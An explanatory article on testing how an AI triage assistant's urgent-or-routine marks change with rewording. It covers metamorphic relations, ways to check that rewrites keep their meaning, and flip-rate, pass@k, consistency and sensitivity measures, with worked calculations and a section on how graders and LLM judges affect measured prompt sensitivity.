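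Rerunning the test does not expose a bad variation. The researchers repeated the failed pairs until each had ten runs. Of the pairs with a bad variation, 46% failed all ten times, compared with 21% of those with real faults. A bad variation changes the question, so the model's answer can reasonably differ from the original in every run. A failure in every run can therefore be a sign that someone should reread the variation.

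Metamorphic tests also miss errors that both outputs share. Harada found one such error, consistent advice to treat severe headaches with self-care. In about 27% of Cho and colleagues' tests, the relation held even though the answer to the original text was wrong. In about 11%, the relation failed even though the answer to the original text was right, so testing only the original texts would have missed these failures.

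CheckList, a testing method from Ribeiro and colleagues, combines three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with known answers, such as "I have crushing chest pain", which a triage assistant must mark urgent. An invariance test changes something irrelevant and requires the output to stay the same. A directional expectation test changes something relevant and requires the output to change in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

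Tests with known answers revealed failures that typing errors did not. Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that rated the tone of a text. Adding a typing error changed the ratings in only 6% to 10% of cases. But on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the services failed at least 90% of the time. They date from 2019 and today's models handle such sentences easily, but steadiness is still weak evidence of competence. CheckList also seems to help testers. In a user study, practitioners who had it wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

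If a system marks messages only as urgent or routine, an urgent message cannot become more urgent. The relation for adding a worrying symptom should therefore be "must not change from urgent to routine".

### Where the variations come from

Messages from real patients are the most convincing source. They show how widely patients' language varies and supply originals for testers to alter, but two messages rarely describe the same complaint in different words, so testers can't use them to separate the effect of wording from the effect of the complaint. The practice could ask a dozen volunteers to describe the same invented case, so that the wording varies naturally while the facts stay fixed. This is slow, and people who imagine a symptom may write more calmly than people who have it.

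Templates give the tester full control over the test messages. The pattern "I have had {symptom} since {time}", with 20 symptoms and 10 times, produces 200 messages with clear meanings. If the assistant fails on headaches only when they began "last night", the tester can easily spot it. However, all 200 messages have the same sentence structure, and an assistant that handles them perfectly may still fail on a rambling paragraph.

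Language models can rewrite thousands of messages cheaply and fluently, but they tend to write like unusually cooperative users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones and found the simulated ones wordy, uniformly polite and quick to volunteer every relevant fact. Customer-service agents succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that real users' language was more direct and emotional, and often confrontational when a service had failed them. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) evaluated 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found that they left out much of what real users do. These studies tested simulated users, not rewrites of single messages,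 but a rewriting model probably has the same habits, so good results on its rewrites may be too optimistic.

The instruction given to the rewriting model also matters. For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, the instruction for swapping a patient's gender ended with "making no other changes". The instruction for colourful language asked only for a more expressive patient, so the model could also describe the pain as worse. It is better to rewrite with a different model from the one under test. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that one of the three models they tested wrote the more complex variations for all three, which may have biased the results.

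### Random sampling and the search for the worst case

If the tester samples from a large pool of possible rewordings at random, in proportion to how often patients use them, the results estimate how often wording changes a mark in ordinary use. The sample will probably not include a rare wording that causes the system to miss a heart attack.

The alternative is to look for the wording on which the system does worst. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) recommends using performance on that wording as a lower bound, and tests this by rewording individual users' questions without changing their meaning. But it found no reliable way to tell in advance which version would be the worst. A search therefore finds only the worst wording the tester tried, and somebody else may find a worse one.

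The result also depends on how long the tester searches. If each rewording of a message has an independent 2% chance of changing its mark, at least one of 20 rewordings will do so for 33% of messages (1 − 0.98²⁰). With 100 rewordings, the share is 87%. The assistant is the same in both cases, so a worst-case figure can't be interpreted without the number of attempts. A search is most useful for the few complaints where a single miss could be fatal, and random sampling is most useful for everything else. A search also picks up results that arose by chance, so the tester has to rerun the wordings it finds.

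### Checking that the meaning survived

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reused the 60 cases on which Ramaswamy and colleagues had tested ChatGPT Health. They had a language model rewrite each case as a patient might put it, under a protocol that forbade adding or removing facts. A physician who had not seen any model's answers then compared every rewrite with its original. Eight rewrites had changed the urgency or content: four softened signs of urgency, two loosened the link in time between symptoms and test results, one made a relative the narrator, and one added "I don't have labs". The researchers replaced all eight. If they had kept them and each had led to a different answer, a system unaffected by wording alone would have appeared brittle in 13% of cases.

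Other models can do part of the checking that a rewrite keeps a question's meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which studied whether models attend first to a living being or to an object, used Gemini 3.8 Flash to rewrite 285 questions. The instructions listed what each rewrite had to keep, including the numbers, the setting and the order of the options. Two other models independently judged whether each rewrite was equivalent to the original, kept the constraints, read naturally and really changed the wording. The last criterion matters because a rewrite that changes almost nothing makes any system look steady. After this screening 262 questions remained, and the researchers found no change of meaning in the 50 they read themselves. That is reassuring, but if the 50 were a random sample, the true rate of changed meaning could still be about 6%.

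Similarity scores are a weaker check. A program turns each text into numbers and measures how close the two sets are. "I took 2 paracetamol" and "I took 20 paracetamol" would presumably score very high, even though they need different responses. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the reworded prompts scored 0.93 on average, and 0.80 is commonly considered high. The researchers still asked three annotators whether each pair of prompts required the same task, which is what matters.

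Even careful rewrites can change a task's difficulty without changing its answer. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' published examples, the task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In a naturalistic variation, the task is to find the population of Paris, which saves the agent two steps. Better performance on this version would not show that the agent handles casual typing well.

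A clinician at the practice could compare each pair side by side, which is the best way to catch a lost or added fact. Subtle shifts in urgency are easier to catch if different clinicians mark the two versions separately, as in Gourabathina and colleagues' experiment, where no physician saw two versions of the same case. They also removed cases with gender-related details before swapping any patient's gender, because the swap would have produced impossible cases, such as pregnant men. The practice should finish these checks before running the messages through the assistant, because a clinician who already knows that the assistant's mark changed may look harder for a reason to excuse the change.

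### An answer that ought to matter, but not this much

Some inputs should affect the output but are unreliable. For example, financial advisers ask clients how much risk they are willing to take, and a client who accepts more risk should normally hold more stocks. But many people give a different answer when asked again. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses an American survey in which the same 3,712 people answered this question in 2007 and 2009. There were four possible answers, and 41% of people chose a different one the second time. The financial crisis must have changed some minds, but in a laboratory study with no crisis in between, 36% of 171 people moved by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10 within six months.

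The researchers described 800 of the surveyed households to seven current models, giving each one's age, education, income and wealth as of 2007. They wrote two versions of each description, which differed only in whether they contained the person's 2007 or 2009 answer about risk. The share of savings that the models recommended for stocks differed between versions by an average of 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points, depending on the model, and by 24 to 35 points among households whose answer had changed. When an identical prompt was sent twice, the share differed by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so chance explains little of the difference. The average difference between versions was 20 points for people under 40 and 10 points for those 60 and over.

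Whether this counts as brittleness depends on how much of a changed answer an adviser should believe. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that share from two quantities. The correlation between people's two answers, ρ, was 0.47. The part of the variation in answers that one could predict from age, income and the other facts, R², was 0.21. The share to believe is then

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

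A client who moves up one level on the questionnaire should therefore move up only a third of a level in the adviser's estimate. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as it should have.

The standard makes the strong assumptions that every difference between the two answers is noise and that a model responds fully to a client's attitude when the prompt describes the answer as very reliable. If the true reliability were 0.8 instead of 0.47, six models would still overreact by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would not differ significantly from the standard. The measurements of the swings are solid, but the estimates of how excessive they are remain much less certain.

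A smaller swing in the advice is not always better, either. When the researchers added a note that about four in ten people later change their answer, most models' advice became steadier. A test that measured only steadiness would have shown an improvement, even though clients who had refused all risk now got advice to hold 22% in stocks instead of 4%.

The researchers then let the adviser ask about a changed answer, in a scripted test with 200 households. One client repeated the previous answer. Another gave an answer one level away and, when asked, said it was a mistake. A third gave the same new answer and confirmed that the change was deliberate. Without the question, the second and third clients produced identical prompts, so no model could distinguish them, and the advice moved by 33.5 points for both. After one question, the mistaken client's advice differed from the stable client's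 by only 1.9 points, while the advice still responded to the deliberate change, by 1.12 times as much as before. By comparison, the note about unreliable answers had roughly halved both movements. This is a best case, because the scripted replies were perfectly clear and the researchers supplied the question.

Two inputs may thus not contain enough information to specify the correct relation between them. The tester can still require the output to move in the right direction, and can measure how far it moves when the same person answers again. The main audit and its checks cost about $98 in model fees, so a small organisation could afford the method. At the practice, a patient may rate the pain of the same stomach ache 5 in the morning and 6 at lunch, and it would be worrying if many marks depended on that one-point difference.

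### A test plan for the message-sorting assistant

Terragni advises starting with five to ten relations specific to the system. The practice can draw some of them from existing triage rules. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) instructed models to go by the most severe signal in a message, and to escalate sooner for infants, elderly or pregnant patients and people with weak immune systems. Under the first rule, adding a trivial request to an emergency message must never make it routine. These rules come from a prompt, not clinical guidelines, so the practice's own clinicians have to approve each relation. They should also write a few dozen plain messages with known marks, because an assistant that was consistently wrong would still satisfy every relation below that doesn't name a mark.

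| Kind of change | Original | Changed version | Expected relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and layout | "I can't keep any water down since last night." | "cant keep any watter down since last nite" | Stay the same |
| Paraphrase | "I get breathless when I lie down." | "Lying flat leaves me short of breath." | Stay the same |
| Order of topics | "I need new inhalers. My wheeze is much worse today." | "My wheeze is much worse today. I need new inhalers." | Stay the same |
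| Irrelevant detail | "I have crushing chest pain." | "I have crushing chest pain. Also, can I move my flu jab to Friday?" | Stay urgent |
| Dialect | "I've been throwing up all day." | "I've been chucking up all day." | Stay the same |
| Date format in the record | "My baby has a fever." Born 2026-11-04 | "My baby has a fever." Born 4 Nov 2026 | Stay urgent |
| Image quality, once the practice accepts photographs | Sharp photograph of a rash | The same photograph, slightly blurred | Stay the same |
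| Patient at higher risk | "I have a headache and swollen hands." | "I'm 34 weeks pregnant and have a headache and swollen hands." | Move to urgent, or stay there |
| Pain score | "Stomach ache, about 4 out of 10." | "Stomach ache, about 8 out of 10." | Must not move towards routine |
| Present or past | "I have chest pain." | "I had chest pain in 2019 and need a copy of the scan." | Move to routine |

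## Running the test and calculating the results

The practice's tester draws 200 old messages at random and prepares six wordings of each: the original, a paraphrase, a version with the topics in another order, one with an irrelevant remark added, one in dialect and one typed hastily on a phone. Clinicians have confirmed that all six mean the same and agreed on the correct mark for each message. The tester sends every wording to the assistant five times, which produces 200 × 6 × 5 = 6,000 outputs.

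Sending each wording only once would take a fifth as many queries, but the result would be hard to interpret. With the figures used below, 130 of the 1,000 rewordings would get a different mark from their original, but about 40 marks would have changed even if the assistant had received the original a second time.

The share of variation that comes from chance also depends on what the tester measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the prompt explained 36% of the variation in the quality of models' ideas, and chance explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained 4% and chance 34%. A tester who compared two prompts by counting the ideas from a single run of each would therefore mostly measure noise.

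### Repeats at temperature zero

Repeats are necessary even at temperature zero because the results still won't be fully deterministic, as Anthropic notes in *Method*, a documentation page for programmers. Several recent models also don't allow that setting. According to Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Opus 5, that model and Claude Opus 4.7 return an error if a programmer changes the temperature from its default. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists the same restriction for Claude Fable 5.1. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message showing that a GPT-5 model accepted only the default of 1.

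*The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls rounding alone an incomplete explanation for this, because the same calculation on the same hardware often rounds the same way every time. The size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, does vary, and it can change the order of the additions. The practice's message might share a batch with three others at dawn and thirty at noon. On his blog, Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which considers this varying server load the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying outputs.

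Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect on a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, across 32,640 next-token choices. When they ran each text alone twice, the model made the same choices both times. When they ran the texts in batches of 32, 62 choices (0.19%) changed. In all 62, the scores of the top two tokens had been less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of all choices.

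Rare changes add up in long outputs. On school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers in their training experiment differed somewhere when the problem was run in a batch of 32 instead of alone. A difference in the working may not change the final answer, but an assistant that reasons for several hundred tokens before it marks a message has many chances to diverge.

In the same experiments, one model gave identical scores for 512-token texts at every batch size tried. At 384 tokens, a batch of 32 made no difference, but batches of 8 and 16 shifted the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the points. A tester who sends all the repeats when traffic is low, or tests only one length of message, may wrongly conclude that the assistant is perfectly repeatable.

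The five runs should take place at different hours on several days, with the wordings in random order. If all the originals ran on a quiet Sunday and all the hasty versions on a busy Monday, an effect of server load would look like an effect of wording. The test should use the same settings that the practice will use. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that testing agents at temperature zero may make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

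Wording can also affect results even when repeats are identical. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models that ranked genes gave very stable results for each prompt, yet two prompts with similar meanings produced different rankings, though a slight difference in emphasis may explain part of this. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) made the same comparison as the practice, with five rewordings of an instruction and five repeats of the original. The repeats were identical, so any disagreement between the rewordings was due to their content. But two of the rewordings changed the instruction's meaning by adding a warning against intervening too much.

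### Separating wording from chance

Take one message in two wordings, and let p and q be the probabilities that the assistant marks them urgent. Two runs of the first wording disagree if one comes out urgent and the other routine, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). For the second wording, the probability is 2q(1 − q). The average of the two is

p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

If the tester instead takes one run of each wording, they disagree with probability

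p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves

p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)²

The extra disagreement between two wordings therefore equals the squared difference between their probabilities. This holds for every message and every pair of wordings, so the average extra disagreement also equals the average squared difference.

The tester can estimate both kinds of disagreement by counting pairs of runs. Five runs of one wording form 10 pairs, which makes 12,000 same-wording pairs in the whole test. Six wordings form 15 pairs, each giving 25 pairs of runs, which makes 75,000 different-wording pairs in the whole test. If 4% of the same-wording pairs and 13% of the different-wording pairs disagree, the excess is 9 percentage points. The mean squared difference between two wordings' probabilities of "urgent" is then 0.09, and its square root, 0.30, is a kind of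 typical gap between those probabilities.

Although that figure is 0.30, most gaps must be tiny and a few very large, because repeats of the same wording disagree only 4% of the time. If every pair of wordings had a gap of 0.30, repeats would disagree at least 21% of the time, since the two probabilities could not both be close to 0 or 1. The plain average gap is at least 0.09, the average squared gap, because no gap exceeds 1. It is at most 0.13, the rate at which different wordings disagree.

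The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the probabilities stay constant during the test, which is another reason to shuffle the order. With more than two possible outputs, the excess equals half the sum of the squared differences over all the outputs. The tester should count a reply that is neither "urgent" nor "routine" as a third output, since dropping such replies would hide some erratic behaviour.

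### One assistant, many scores

To compare the measures in use, suppose we could see how the assistant really treats the 200 messages.

| Messages | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| 114 | Always right |
| 16 | Always wrong |
| 16 | Right half the time, whatever the wording |
| 47 | Always wrong in one of the six wordings, always right in the other five |
| 7 | Always right in hasty typing, always wrong in the other five |

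This assistant produces the rates above. Repeats disagree half the time on the 16 toss-up messages, which gives 8 out of 200, or 4%. On the 54 messages in the last two rows, the odd wording appears in 5 of the 15 pairs, so a third of the pairs disagree. That adds 18 out of 200, or 9%. All the following figures are this assistant's expected averages, and an actual test's results would vary around them.

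The flip rate is the number of pairs with different marks divided by the number of pairs that should have had the same mark. Here it is 13%, or 9 percentage points above chance. Calculating it doesn't require anyone to know the correct marks, and the tester can do it separately for each kind of rewording.

| Wording | Accuracy | Marks that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | – |
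| Paraphrase | 82.5% | 10.5% |
| Other order of topics | 82% | 11% |
| Irrelevant remark | 81.5% | 11.5% |
| Dialect | 81% | 12% |
| Hasty typing | 80% | 20% |

The best-to-worst spread is the highest accuracy of any wording minus the lowest. Changing the wording reverses the mark on more than a quarter of the messages here, but the spread is only 2.5 points because the wording that gets a different mark varies from message to message. Chance also inflates the spread. Even if all six wordings were equally good, the 16 toss-up messages alone would produce a spread of about one point with five runs and about 2.5 points with a single run.

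Prompt robustness, as Rabanser and colleagues calculate it, is a ratio of accuracies with a cap of 1:

R = min(accuracy on rewordings / accuracy on originals, 1)

The assistant marks 160 of the 200 original messages correctly and 160 of the hastily typed versions correctly, so the ratio for hasty typing is 1, the perfect score. But its marks change on 40 messages (20%), with 20 going from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. Across all five kinds of rewording, its average accuracy is 81.4%, slightly above the 80% on the originals, and the cap again reduces the ratio to 1.

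A ratio of accuracies shows only whether rewording makes the system worse overall. The simplest remedy is to report the two counts, 20 and 20, beside it. The cap also pulls the average slightly below 1 for a system that wording does not affect, because chance pushes the ratio above 1 about as often as below it and the cap lowers only the high values.

Worst-case accuracy is the average accuracy across messages, counting only each message's least accurate wording. The assistant is always right on every wording of 114 messages and right half the time on the 16 toss-ups, so its worst-case accuracy is (114 + 8) / 200 = 61%. An actual test would give about 59%, because with only five runs, at least one wording of a toss-up message will usually score below half by chance.

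### Success at least once, or every time

Two common measures depend on the number of attempts, k. pass@k is the share of tasks that the system solves at least once in k attempts. pass^k is the share that it solves in all k, and Kelly and colleagues trace it to work by Yao and colleagues in 2024. If a system was right in c of n runs of a task, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

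pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose the assistant was right in three of five runs and k is 2. The five runs form ten pairs. In one pair both runs are wrong, and in three pairs both are right, so pass@2 is 0.9 and pass^2 is 0.3. Every pair is a genuine set of two attempts, which is why the average over pairs is correct in the long run. The shortcut of squaring the observed success rate gives 0.36 for pass^2 and is too high on average, because squaring exaggerates lucky results more than it shrinks unlucky ones.

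For the original wording, the assistant's pass@5 is 84% and its pass^5 is 76%. Estimating pass^5 from its 80% accuracy alone would give 0.8⁵ = 33%, which is far too low because the errors fall mostly on the same messages. Similarly, Pan and colleagues note that teams of agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gives the wrong answer.

Across all six wordings, the assistant is right at least once for 92% of messages but right in all 30 outputs for only 57%, a gap of 35 points. The gap is about 8 points when the wording stays the same and only chance varies.

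### The Princeton consistency score

For each task, Rabanser and colleagues calculate (2p − 1)², where p is now the share of runs that succeed, and average it over the tasks. A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. Since (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), the score is 1 minus twice the rate at which one of two runs succeeds and the other fails. For the assistant, the score is 1 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.92.

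The score comes out too high when there are few runs. Five runs cannot split evenly, so even a toss-up scores at least 0.04, and on average it scores 0.2 instead of 0. The practice would probably measure about 0.94. The difference is small here, but it would matter for a system with many toss-ups, and it makes scores from tests with different numbers of runs hard to compare. It is safer to use the published version of the formula, because Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge a mistake in an earlier preprint.

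The score measures how consistently an agent succeeds or fails, not whether it repeats the same answer. An agent that gave five different wrong answers to a question would have p = 0 and a perfect score of 1. This can't happen when only two marks are possible, but an assistant that drafts replies to patients could give five different pieces of bad advice and still be scored as consistent.

For agents, Rabanser and colleagues therefore also compare the steps. Suppose an agent opens the patient's record, reads a note and books a visit, but in the next run reads the note before opening the record. The two runs contain the same actions equally often, so they score 1 for the mix of actions. Turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so they score 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, for order. A third score covers cost and time. It equals e^(−x), where x is the average ratio of the standard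 deviation to the mean. If the standard deviation is typically half the mean, the score is e^(−0.5), or 0.61.

### Sensitivity and consistency

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose two measures for systems that sort texts into classes. They average the system's predictions for a text over all the wordings. If P(y) is the resulting share for class y and there are C classes, the sensitivity is

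S = −Σ P(y) ln P(y) / ln C

Sensitivity is the entropy of the averaged prediction, scaled so that 0 means the same class every time and 1 means an even split. Like the flip rate, it can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. A message that the assistant marks differently in one of six wordings has a sensitivity of 0.65. Entropy rises steeply with the first few deviations, so the score can't be read as a percentage.

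A toss-up message has the maximum sensitivity of 1, although its wording doesn't affect the result. The assistant's average sensitivity is 0.26, and almost a third of that comes from the 16 toss-ups. Errica and colleagues largely avoided this problem by setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random choices. They explicitly left run-to-run uncertainty out of their study. A tester who can't control those settings should subtract the disagreement between repeats, as above, instead of relying on sensitivity.

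Their other measure, consistency, compares different texts that belong to the same class. (Rabanser and colleagues use the word for repeats of one task.) For two texts with averaged predictions P and Q, it is

1 − ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Suppose two messages are both truly urgent, and the assistant marks the first urgent in five of its six wordings and the second in one of six. Their consistency is 1 − 4/6, or 0.33. If urgent and routine messages were spread across the five groups above in the same proportions, the assistant's average consistency would be about 0.72.

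Errica and colleagues reworded the instruction that the model receives with every text. If the system is sensitive but consistent, a rewording tends to cause similar mistakes across texts of the same class, and rewriting the instruction may help. If it is inconsistent, the same rewording causes different mistakes on different texts, and the model may be the problem. The practice could run this test on the assistant's instruction, separately from its test of patients' wordings.

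In their experiments, when Llama 3 had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, giving it one worked example per class cut its sensitivity from 0.157 to 0.048 and raised its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.57 to 0.82. But low sensitivity did not guarantee accuracy. Llama 3's sensitivity was 0.030 on two other tasks, yet its F1 score was 0.58 on one and 0.83 on the other.

### How certain the results are

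The flip rate of 13% is based on 75,000 pairs, but the 375 pairs from each message are not independent, since they all involve the same symptoms and the same few outputs. If the test had included ten fewer difficult messages, thousands of pairs would have changed together. A standard formula for independent comparisons would give a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point, which is too small.

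The tester should therefore resample by message. A computer draws 200 messages at random from the 200, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all 30 outputs for each message it draws and recalculates the flip rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For this assistant, the interval would be about 10.5% to 15.5% for the flip rate and about 7 to 11 points for the excess over chance. The 75,000 pairs estimate the flip rate about as precisely as 680 independent comparisons would.

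The same method works for differences. Hasty typing changed 20% of marks and dialect changed 12%, and resampling by message gives an interval of roughly 3 to 13 points for the 8-point difference. If the tester had no reason to suspect hasty typing beforehand, they would be wise to confirm the finding on new messages, because the worst of five results is often partly due to chance. The interval also reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of messages, and a different set of paraphrases might have given a different flip rate.

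The tester could have produced the same number of outputs, 6,000, by using 500 messages with two runs of each wording. That design is better for estimating an overall rate because it would have narrowed the margin of error on the excess from about 2.1 points to 1.4. However, the clinicians would have had to check 2,500 rewordings instead of 1,000.

Five runs per wording are better than two for identifying which messages are sensitive to wording. Suppose all five runs of one wording come out routine and the other 25 outputs are urgent. If wording had no effect, the probability of all five routine results falling on one wording would be 6 / C(30, 5), or about 1 in 24,000. With two runs per wording, the equivalent pattern would arise by chance 1 time in 11, so across hundreds of messages the tester could not tell which ones were actually sensitive. Even five runs can miss a moderate weakness,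 since an assistant that is right 90% of the time will get all five right 59% of the time.

Published tests have used different numbers of rewordings and repeats. Errica and colleagues used 30 rewordings and saw little change when they added more. *Introducing HALC* (2025) tested 100 versions of a prompt on two open models that labelled comments. The range of results narrowed as the number of repeats rose from 2 to 50, and the results of better-performing prompts also varied less.

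A test with no flips does not prove that the true flip rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the probability of seeing no flips in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with the result, approximately 3/n. After 300 cases without a flip, the true rate could still be about 1%, or three messages a day at a practice that receives 300. The cases must be separate messages, because 300 outputs from ten messages provide very little evidence about how the system would handle an eleventh. If only 20 of the messages mention chest pain and none of them flips, the rate for chest pain could still be as high as 14%.

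### Which number suits which decision

| Measure | The assistant's result | Requires correct answers? | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, with the rate for repeats beside it | 13% and 4% | No | Whether patients with the same complaint get the same treatment |
| Accuracy by wording, and the spread | 80% to 82.5% | Yes | Which of two assistants to buy |
| Prompt-robustness ratio | 1 | Yes | Whether rewording lowers accuracy overall |
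| Worst-case accuracy | 61% | Yes | Where to look for dangerous wordings |
| pass@5, original wording | 84% | Yes | Whether to let staff choose the best of several drafts |
| pass^5, original wording | 76% | Yes | Whether to rely on a task that has to work every time |
| Outcome consistency | 0.92 | Yes | Whether to reduce chance, for example by voting |
| Sensitivity and consistency | 0.26 and 0.72 | Only for consistency | Whether to rewrite the instruction or change the model |

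pass@k is misleading for the nurse's queue, because nobody there compares five marks and picks the right one. It would suit a tool that drafts five replies to a patient for a doctor to choose from.

Separating the effect of wording from chance also shows which fixes could work. The practice could run the assistant five times on each message and take the majority mark. For a message that the assistant gets right 90% of the time, this would cut the disagreement between repeats from 18% to under 2%. It would not help with the 16 toss-ups. It also would not help with the 54 messages whose mark depends on the wording, because all five runs of the same wording get the same mark. Most of this assistant's flips come from wording, so the practice would pay five times as much for almost no improvement.

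## Checking that the grader is not causing the variation

The flip rates above assume that the tester can tell which mark the assistant gave. That assumption is safe when the assistant answers "urgent" or "routine", because a program can compare two words. Suppose the practice wants a version that writes the nurse a sentence of advice, such as "Ring her this morning", and the tester uses a second model to classify each sentence as urgent or routine. This second model is a grader, which means any rule, program or person that decides whether an output is correct. If it misclassifies some sentences, the assistant can look more or less brittle than it is.

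### Flaw or artefact

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the grading. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, putting each question into 12 templates that varied the instructions, the option labels and the required answer format. They graded the answers first by conventional rules and then with a judge, a language model that decides whether an answer matches the correct one.

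One conventional rule counts the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", only one of the two words matches and the answer scores 0.5. If another template elicits "50 years", the score is 1, although the model has given the same answer both times. Another rule, log-likelihood scoring, calculates the probability the model assigns to each option of a multiple-choice question and treats the most probable option as the model's choice, without using a written answer.

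With log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, on school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, and it fell to half a point when a judge graded the answers. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Llama-2, from 2023, also became far steadier with a judge, so the difference isn't explained by newer models. On mathematics problems, a rule that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as the judge's, so a rule can work well if it isn't too rigid.

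Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found a grading fault in their own test of small open models. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, average accuracy on science questions appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. The scoring program checked for the answer's letter only at the start of the output or of its last line, but the models had put it in the middle of a sentence. A program that searched the same outputs for phrases such as "the correct answer is" measured accuracy at 76%.

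*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) offers weaker support. It replaced only the correct option in multiple-choice questions with whichever paraphrase the model scored highest, and accuracy rose by about 8% to 14%. This shows that the wording of an option affects log-likelihood scores. But the correct option got several chances to score well and each wrong option got only one, so some of the gain would have appeared even if the model was guessing.

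Hua and colleagues' data also show that part of the sensitivity is real. Three students graded answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others, and on the hardest science benchmark the share was 48%. Hua and colleagues saw little variation in these results, but the same results look worse to someone who asks only one question. On the school science questions, 14% of Gemma-2's answers changed between right and wrong, but its average accuracy barely moved because the gains and losses cancelled out, as they did in the practice's prompt-robustness ratio. Some of the changes may be run-to-run variation, which the researchers reduced but did not measure.

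### Judges are sensitive to wording too

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) replied in *JudgeSense* that replacing a rule with a judge leaves open how consistent the judge is. They gave 25 judging models 880 items from human-labelled datasets. Each judge saw each item under two wordings of an instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and received each wording twice. They then subtracted the agreement between answers to identical prompts from the agreement between answers to reworded ones, the same correction for chance that the practice's tester makes.

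| What the judge decides | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|
| Which of two passages is more relevant | 3.4 points |
| Which of two responses is better | 4.5 points |
| Whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| How coherent a summary is, from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |

When the researchers allowed for the similarity of models from the same developer, only the last two losses were clearly above 2 points, the smallest loss they considered important in practice. Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale. When they merged the ratings into high and low, that loss fell to 7.4 points. Losses also varied considerably between judges, from about 1 to 14 points on the true-or-false task. No independent reader checked that the paired instructions meant the same thing, though their full text is public and most look very close.

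A noisy judge can appear insensitive to wording. If a judge always says yes to one wording of an instruction and always no to another, rewording lowers its agreement with itself by 100 points. If noise changes its chances of saying yes to 70% and 30%, it disagrees with itself only 16 points (0.4²) more often across the two wordings than when the same wording is repeated. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore did not interpret results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time on repeated runs of the same wording.

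*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a larger effect. It tested five judging models on 12 data sets, with five wordings of each instruction. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.89 when the instruction stayed the same. When the wording changed, agreement was 0.24 according to the paper's text, but averaged 0.40 in its results table. People rating answers under the same rewordings reached 0.80. When the judges compared four models' answers to factual questions, rewording changed a model's rank in 43% of comparisons, but in one test of conversation the ranking never changed.

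Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority for that question. At temperature zero, this was 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Rewording the instruction changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, but the pairs were deliberately close, and in close cases a majority can also change by chance. Yagubyan also shuffled the answers' order between runs, and both judges were sensitive to order on most questions.

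None of these experiments refutes Hua and colleagues' main result. Their judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether another answer matched it, which is much easier than rating coherence. Its verdicts agreed closely with the students' on most benchmarks, and a second judge gave almost the same scores. The researchers also kept the judge's instruction fixed within each benchmark, so sensitivity to that instruction could not by itself have created or removed differences between templates. But another, equally reasonable instruction might have given different scores.

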